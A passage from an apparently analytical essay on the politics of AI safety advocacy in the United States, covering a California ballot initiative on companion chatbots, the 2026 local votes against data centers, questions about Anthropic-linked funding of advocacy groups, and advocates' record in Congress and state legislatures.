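Unions have been less decisive so far. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. In 2025 he also vetoed a bill sponsored by California's labor federation that would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers. Fear of job losses gives unions a reason to campaign on AI, but they mostly want rules about how employers use it, so a law that satisfied them might not affect how companies test dangerous models.

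### The California children's initiative

California lets citizens propose laws directly to voters, which gives advocates a way around the governor's veto. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors. The bill's sponsor, the child-safety group Common Sense Media, then proposed a ballot initiative, and OpenAI filed a competing one in December. In January 2026 they merged the two into a proposal that included age checks, limits on advertising to children and independent safety audits. OpenAI promised $10 million for the campaign.

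The California initiative would have needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the November ballot, but its backers dropped it and turned to the legislature.

A ballot initiative can be useful even if nobody votes on it. In 2018 the property developer Alastair Mactaggart gathered enough signatures for a privacy initiative, then withdrew it when California passed a privacy law. Technology companies preferred a law that legislators could easily amend later. Common Sense Media gained similar bargaining power with OpenAI, which agreed to back rules for its own product but also became a co-author of the proposal. A company that can afford a rival initiative can make the original harder to pass, which gives the original's sponsors a reason to compromise.

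### What the data center votes meant

In November 2026, voters backed limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local measures. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Granville, Piqua and several other Ohio towns banned data centers outright, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

The votes were about data centers, not AI safety. Trapnell describes worries about water, noise, land and the electricity grid, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds power bills and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, credits years of work by Black environmental organizers. Michael Kleinman, head of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, still declared in *Statement* (2026)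 that "the pro-human movement is winning". AI safety advocates may benefit from the election, but there is little sign that they caused these results.

The 40 of 41 figure also overstates how widespread the opposition is, because measures like these reach the ballot mainly where a data center is already controversial. This is a version of the selection problem. But broader surveys also find opposition. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers.

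It is less clear how much this anger affected congressional elections. Hiscott and Hendrycks cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. More people said the same about corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war, and voters could name several factors. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes outside certain local races.

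The anger can help safety advocates by making the industry's support a liability for candidates, which weakens the threat from its super PACs. It may also slow the growth of the computing power that companies use to train larger models. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the data center capacity planned in the United States. But companies could build in other states or countries instead, which would not make their models safer.

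A politician can also satisfy angry voters without doing anything about dangerous models. Before the election, the only AI measure that seemed to have a chance in Congress was about electricity costs. A town that bans a data center has solved its own problem and has no further reason to ask for independent testing. The safety groups would have to persuade these voters that data centers and model safety are connected, which many may not believe.

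### Whose interests the money serves

Critics can point out that much of the safety groups' money comes from billionaires and an AI company. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, counts Anthropic's political donations with the rest of the industry's. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he has said he moved his stake into a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Neither the Secure AI Project nor Public First Action publicly names its donors.

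The economic argument is more serious than the one about personal connections. The cost of complying with safety rules often doesn't grow with a company's size. A cost of $5 million a year is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million but 0.05% for one with $10 billion. In *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), former diplomat James Andrew Lewis said regulation helps a company because "it hinders your competitors." Anthropic said SB 53 would formalize what it already did. Its newer proposal, which would let governments block a risky model, might be harder for a newcomer to satisfy than for a company with a large safety team.

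The laws passed so far give this argument limited support. The main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which includes Anthropic but excludes most start-ups. The rules could still disadvantage a company just above that threshold. Complying also costs little for a company that already does what the rules require, so Anthropic's support for them is weak evidence that it is acting against its own interests.

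There is better evidence that the advocacy groups don't simply follow Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode sponsored SB 1047 in a stricter form than Anthropic wanted. The groups' donors also include people with no obvious stake in the company. Public First Action is harder to judge because it depends more heavily on Anthropic. One test would be whether it campaigns for a rule that Anthropic opposes and that would cost the company a lot of money.

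Advocates also argue that refusing such money would leave politics to the companies that want fewer rules. That is a fair reply to people who criticize only one side, but not to the Campaign Legal Center, whose proposed limits would apply to both.

### Blocking, amending and enacting

AI safety advocates have been most successful at blocking legislation. Congress twice rejected bans on state AI laws in 2025, despite the wealth of the companies that backed them. The advocates needed allies and a stage at which each bill was easy to stop, but their warnings about a loophole seem to have influenced at least one important senator. They had no similar way to stop Trump's executive order, because it didn't need a vote. Democratic control of Congress should make blocking legislation easier from January.

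AI safety advocates have a mixed record on amendments. The 2026 federal draft included the kind of safeguards they had been asking for, which the 2025 proposals lacked, though its sponsors also needed votes from Democrats. In California and New York, most of the important late changes went against the advocates. They seem to do better in public fights, where they can draw on popular support, than in private talks about definitions and penalties, which few voters follow.

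Advocates have found it hardest to get new laws enacted. The state laws require companies to disclose more but largely leave them to decide what is safe. In October 2026, POGO reported at least 99 AI bills in Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms, but Congress has passed no general safety law. It did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, which targets sexual images posted without consent, including AI-made ones. ARI lobbied on that bill, but so did many others, and Meta and the first lady supported it. The bill dealt with a harm that voters already understood and that no company wanted to defend.

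Hashim expects Congress to pass a much stronger law in early 2027, requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models, partly because he thinks AI companies will soften their opposition. The filibuster or Trump's veto could still stop it. Advocates would also have to agree on what they want. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute between those who want companies to stop making AI more capable and those who want the most responsible developers to stay ahead. A law allowing new models to be released after testing and government approval could satisfy the second group but seem too weak to the first.
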